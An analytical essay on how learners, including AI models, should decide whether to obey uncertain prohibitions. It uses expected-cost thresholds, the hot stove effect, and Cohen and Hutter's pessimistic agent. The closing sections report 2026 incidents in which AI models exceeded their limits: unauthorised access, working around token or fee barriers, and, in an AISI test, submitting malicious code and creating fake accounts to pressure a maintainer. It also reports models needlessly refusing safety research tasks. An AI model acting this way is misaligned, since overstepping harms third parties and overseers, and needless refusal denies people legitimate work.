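Better training examples can reduce both kinds of error, but a learner usually has to act before it knows which rules are real. Suppose a newcomer's phone rings in the library's reading room, and the newcomer thinks there is a 20% chance that the library forbids calls. Whether to answer depends on both that probability and how bad each mistake would be: taking a call when calls are forbidden, or missing one when they are allowed.

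### The threshold for obeying

Let c be the cost of holding back when no prohibition exists, such as a missed call. Let L be the added harm of a violation when the prohibition is real, meaning the harm done minus whatever the learner gained from the act. If the prohibition is real with probability p, the costs are:

| | No prohibition (probability 1 − p) | Real prohibition (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
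| Hold back | c | 0 |
| Go ahead | 0 | L |

Holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and going ahead has an expected cost of p × L. Holding back is therefore the better choice when

p > c / (c + L)

If L equals c, the threshold is 50%, and the newcomer should answer the phone. If L is 99 times c, perhaps because people in the room are taking an exam, the threshold is 1%, and the newcomer should let the phone ring even if the chance of a rule were only 2%.

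A learner that turns beliefs into actions has a threshold like this even if its designer never considered how bad each error is. The newcomer in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard obeyed a norm once it was 95% sure, a rule that makes sense only if needless restraint is 19 times as bad as a violation. By contrast, Cranefield and colleagues' agent obeyed some norms it considered less likely than "no norm", as if violations were the worse error.

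### Low priors and high stakes

Combining the threshold with Bayes' rule gives a simple condition for holding back:

prior odds × likelihood ratio × (L / c) > 1

Making a violation ten times as harmful therefore has the same effect on the decision as making the prohibition ten times as likely at the start. A learner can believe that prohibitions are rare and still be careful about those that are dangerous to violate.

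The robot that chooses among three zones shows how much difference this makes. Its observer started with odds of 500 to 1 against a prohibition. The table gives the number of moves the observer must see before it obeys, if everyone complies.

| Harm of a violation, L | Threshold | Act otherwise chosen a third of the time | Act otherwise chosen 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times c | 1% | 4 moves | 162 moves |
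| Equal to c | 50% | 16 moves | 619 moves |
| 1/19 of c | 95% | 23 moves | 912 moves |

If L is more than 500 times c, the observer obeys before it has seen a single move.

This only works if the prohibition is among the learner's hypotheses. A rule that the learner has never generated, or that its language can't express, gets no probability, so lowering the threshold doesn't help.

The learner must also estimate how much harm breaking a rule would do, which is difficult when it doesn't know what the rule is for. The harm from breaking a typical rule is a poor guide. Suppose 99% of the prohibitions in a laboratory are minor, with L equal to c, while breaking any of the other 1% does 10,000 times as much harm as needless restraint. A newcomer who assumes that an unexplained prohibition is a typical one will use a threshold of 50%. But the average harm is about 101 times c, so the right threshold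 is about 1%.

It also matters whether the learner applies the threshold to each norm or to each act. Suppose 20 independent rules might forbid the same act, and each has a 0.8% chance of being real. None reaches a 1% threshold, but the chance that at least one is real is about 15%, so the learner should avoid the act.

A low threshold can make a learner obey invented prohibitions. With a threshold of 1%, the orchard newcomer would have obeyed all 31 candidate prohibitions from the start, including the ban on moving while facing east, because each had a prior of 5%. A stronger parsimony prior would help here, although it also makes a learner slower to notice real prohibitions. If 10,000 conceivable bans on different acts share a total probability of 50%, each gets 0.005%, and a cautious learner can ignore them until it has some evidence.

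Often the learner can just ask. Let a be the loss from asking, c the loss from needless restraint, and L the loss from breaking a rule. If asking always gets the right answer, it is the best choice when p, the probability that a rule exists, lies between a/L and 1 − a/c. Suppose a is a tenth of c. When L equals c, the learner should ask if p is between 10% and 90%. When L is 99 times c, that range widens to between 0.1% and 90%. A larger L therefore justifies many more questions, as well as more restraint.

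### Which mistakes get corrected

The threshold so far treats each decision as a single event, but a learner may face the same choice many times. It may find out that it was wrong if it goes ahead, but it usually learns nothing if it holds back.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, explored the hot stove effect as a possible explanation for why people and organisations often seem averse to risk and change. Observers tend to attribute this aversion to character. They named the effect after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, not even a cold one. A learner that pursues what it thinks is good and avoids what it thinks is bad will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates, as Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*.

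Suppose the reading room allows bottled water, but each time a newcomer drinks, there is a 20% chance that someone nearby frowns for an unrelated reason. If newcomers give up drinking after one frown, 89% of them will have stopped by their tenth drink. They have invented a prohibition, and since they no longer drink, they won't discover their mistake. Denrell shows that the bias also arises when learners only choose the disappointing option less often, because they then get less information about it.

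Newcomers can correct the mistake if they see regular readers drinking. But watching others doesn't help when everyone believes in the same imaginary rule, which is how the orchard's pointless norms persisted.

A violation, on the other hand, may bring a sanction that reveals the rule. To see how much this matters, suppose the same choice will come up 1,000 times, and L is 99 times c. One learner always holds back. Another goes ahead until someone sanctions it, then stops. If V is the average number of violations before it stops, counting the one that brings the sanction, holding back is better when

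p > 1,000c / (1,000c + V × L)

| Chance that a violation is sanctioned | Average violations, V | Threshold for always holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.02 | 91% |
| 10% | 10 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0% | 1,000 | 1% |

When sanctions are reliable, a learner should try the act unless it is almost sure the act is prohibited. Trying it risks one violation, whereas obeying an invented prohibition could mean missing 1,000 opportunities. When nobody reacts to violations, the threshold falls back to 1%. The threshold also stays low when one violation does enormous damage. If L is a million times c, it is about 0.1% even if others sanction 98% of violations, because the sanction comes after the damage.

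Detection can also be slow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A model that relied on sanctions to learn this norm could have broken it many times in those months.

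### The case for liberty

This calculation supports natural liberty when violations do little harm and are easy to notice. Gaus and Nichols defend it on broader grounds, arguing that a morality based on natural liberty is much better suited to open societies, where people constantly face situations that no rule anticipated. Under residual prohibition, somebody has to establish a permission before anyone may try something new. Adapting a complaint by the economist Amartya Sen, they object that nobody could do anything without first getting moral approval.

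This argument is strongest when applied to what a whole society can learn. When one person tries a new tool or way of living, everyone else can learn from the result, so the total benefit can be far larger than the experimenter's own. A society that forbids whatever it hasn't yet approved has the hot stove problem on a large scale, because it loses that benefit and has no way to measure the loss.

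The philosophers Rainer Forst and Stephen Macedo doubt that liberty should get this special status. As Gaus and Nichols read them, they worry that a presumption of liberty escapes the need for justification and tilts morality towards liberty at the expense of equality or justice. An experiment may also benefit one person and harm another.

Gaus and Nichols ask which system of rules a society should have, whereas a newcomer learning norms is trying to find out which rules it already has. An act that is new to the newcomer may be one the community tried long ago, regretted and banned. Trying it again would then do harm and teach the community nothing.

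Criminal law has a similar principle, no punishment without law. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars states from convicting people of acts that were not crimes when they committed them. The principle lets people plan their lives without guessing what a court might later punish. It also puts the burden of an unclear rule on the state, which is sensible because a legislature can remove the doubt for everyone by stating the rule once.

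However, the principle limits punishment, and an act can do serious harm even if no law prohibits it. The principle also assumes that people can look up the law, which is why ignorance of a published law is usually no defence. Most social norms have never been written down. A newcomer who breaks one may not deserve punishment, but breaking it can still do harm, and it would have been better to ask first.

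### The case for precaution

Precaution is most attractive when a mistake can't be undone. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. An artificial agent poses an added difficulty because its designers can't list every disaster it should avoid.

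Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent for this problem. The agent seeks rewards and assigns probabilities to many models of how the world might respond to its acts. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It can also let a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe, choose the next act. It defers more often when the mentor might earn much more, and always when every plan could turn out to be worthless.

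Cohen and Hutter prove that for any event in a very broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't need to describe the event or even know about it. The proof compares the true model of the world with an altered copy in which all rewards stop forever once the event happens. Until then, the two models predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour either one. If the agent keeps the altered model in its set of models, causing the event looks worthless to it, and it chooses another plan or calls the mentor.

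The altered model resembles a prohibition that nobody has broken, or one that nobody has had a chance to break. An agent with β at 99% always considers any model to which it assigns more than 1% probability. The threshold rule has the same cut-off when L is 99 times c.

A parsimony prior makes the guarantee harder to achieve, because the altered model needs extra bits to describe the event. Let w be the prior probability of the true model, and r the prior of the altered model divided by w. The chance that the agent causes the event is then at most

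(1 − β) / (r × w)

With a description-length prior, ten extra bits make r equal to 1/1,024. If w is 0.5, β must be about 99.998% to keep the chance to 5%. With 20 extra bits, β must be about 99.999998%. So even this very cautious agent can miss a complicated enough prohibition unless its designers make it more pessimistic.

The obvious objection is that the agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones. Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary, "Change is useless", that an event of this kind that has never happened will, with high probability, have no value to the agent as a means to its goal. This is nearly the opposite of what Gaus and Nichols want. But the agent doesn't have to imitate its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of calling the mentor falls towards zero. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose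 between an act worth 1 and an act worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better act more than half the time.

Nobody could run the full agent in practice either, because it considers too many models, and Cohen and Hutter have no bound on how long it takes to match the mentor. The guarantee requires the true model to be among those the agent considers, and it covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor causes a disaster once, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it. In reviewing related work, Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

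### When developers count refusal as a harm

A language model that refuses everything would never break a rule about harmful answers, but its developers would not consider it safe. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats excessive caution as a real drawback. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible.

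The constitution also contains something close to the threshold rule. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, would use the answer to hurt others. It can help with other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small. Here p is the share of senders who would misuse the answer. A threshold of one in a thousand means L is 999 times c, and one in a million means L is about a million times c.

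Needless refusals can also harm safety. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that some models often refused research tasks relevant to AI safety. If those tasks would have helped prevent accidents, refusing them was not the cautious choice.

OpenAI's work on safe completions adds an option between answering and refusing, in which the model gives whatever part of the answer is safe. Suppose 2% of the people who ask a question would misuse a full answer, and L is 99 times c. Suppose also that honest users lose 30% as much from a general answer without the dangerous details as they would from a refusal, and that the general answer does 5% as much harm as a full one.

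| Response | Average cost per request |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.98c |
| Refusal | 0.98c |
| General answer | 0.39c |

Following the threshold rule alone would lead to refusal here, though the general answer is much better. That advantage depends on the general answer doing only 5% of the harm of a full one. If it did half the harm, its loss would be 1.28c, and refusing would be better.

The objection to these policies is that developers may misjudge how much harm each kind of error does. Honest users who are refused complain or switch to a competitor, so the developer soon learns about needless refusals, and low refusal rates help to sell a product. The harm from a bad answer often falls on people who never used the model, and it may be impossible to trace to that answer. A developer that learns from complaints would therefore tend to overestimate c relative to L. This reverses the usual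 hot stove problem, because the feedback corrects needless refusals more reliably than harmful answers.

### Breaking a rule without missing it

These arguments all assume that a learner will obey a prohibition once it thinks the prohibition is likely and serious enough. Incidents that became known or were explained more fully in October 2026 show that this assumption may not hold.

The most serious incident happened when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case,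 in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

This looks like a missed prohibition, but the testers had in effect left the prohibition unstated and relied on the models to supply it. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models had no instruction to avoid the internet. Cyber Daily, a security news site, reports that a configuration error left the exercise with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI told the site that it had not previously been clear whether models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against such behaviour.

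AISI's later experiments make that explanation less convincing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model in simulated replications of the test. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

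A model that wrongly believes a target is simulated has made a mistake about the facts, and it can make that mistake while knowing that attacking real people is wrong. Even a sincere belief would rarely justify the attack. Suppose the model was 90% sure that the maintainer was simulated, and that attacking a real person is 99 times as bad as giving up on the exercise. The attack would then be justified only if the chance that the maintainer was real was below about 1%. The model put that chance at 10%, so it should have stopped.

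The model's answers to direct questions are harder to interpret. They suggest that it knew the attack was harmful and went ahead anyway, but the questions may have brought to mind a norm it wasn't considering as it worked, much as people tend to think of a prohibition only when someone mentions the forbidden act. If so, a reminder during the task might have stopped the attack.

Some less serious cases probably involve a mixture of errors. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. Claude may have submitted the form because it hadn't inferred that it shouldn't. It clearly ran into a barrier when the data required a token or a fee, but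 it may have seen a technical obstacle rather than a sign that it lacked permission. Scobee and Sastry's constraint learner can similarly fail to tell a speed limit from a weak engine.

The remedy depends on which of these failures occurred. Clearer instructions, a weaker preference for "no rule" or a lower threshold could help a model that missed a prohibition. These changes do not address the problem if the model already predicts that it will harm a real person and continues, because the failure did not come from its beliefs about the rule.
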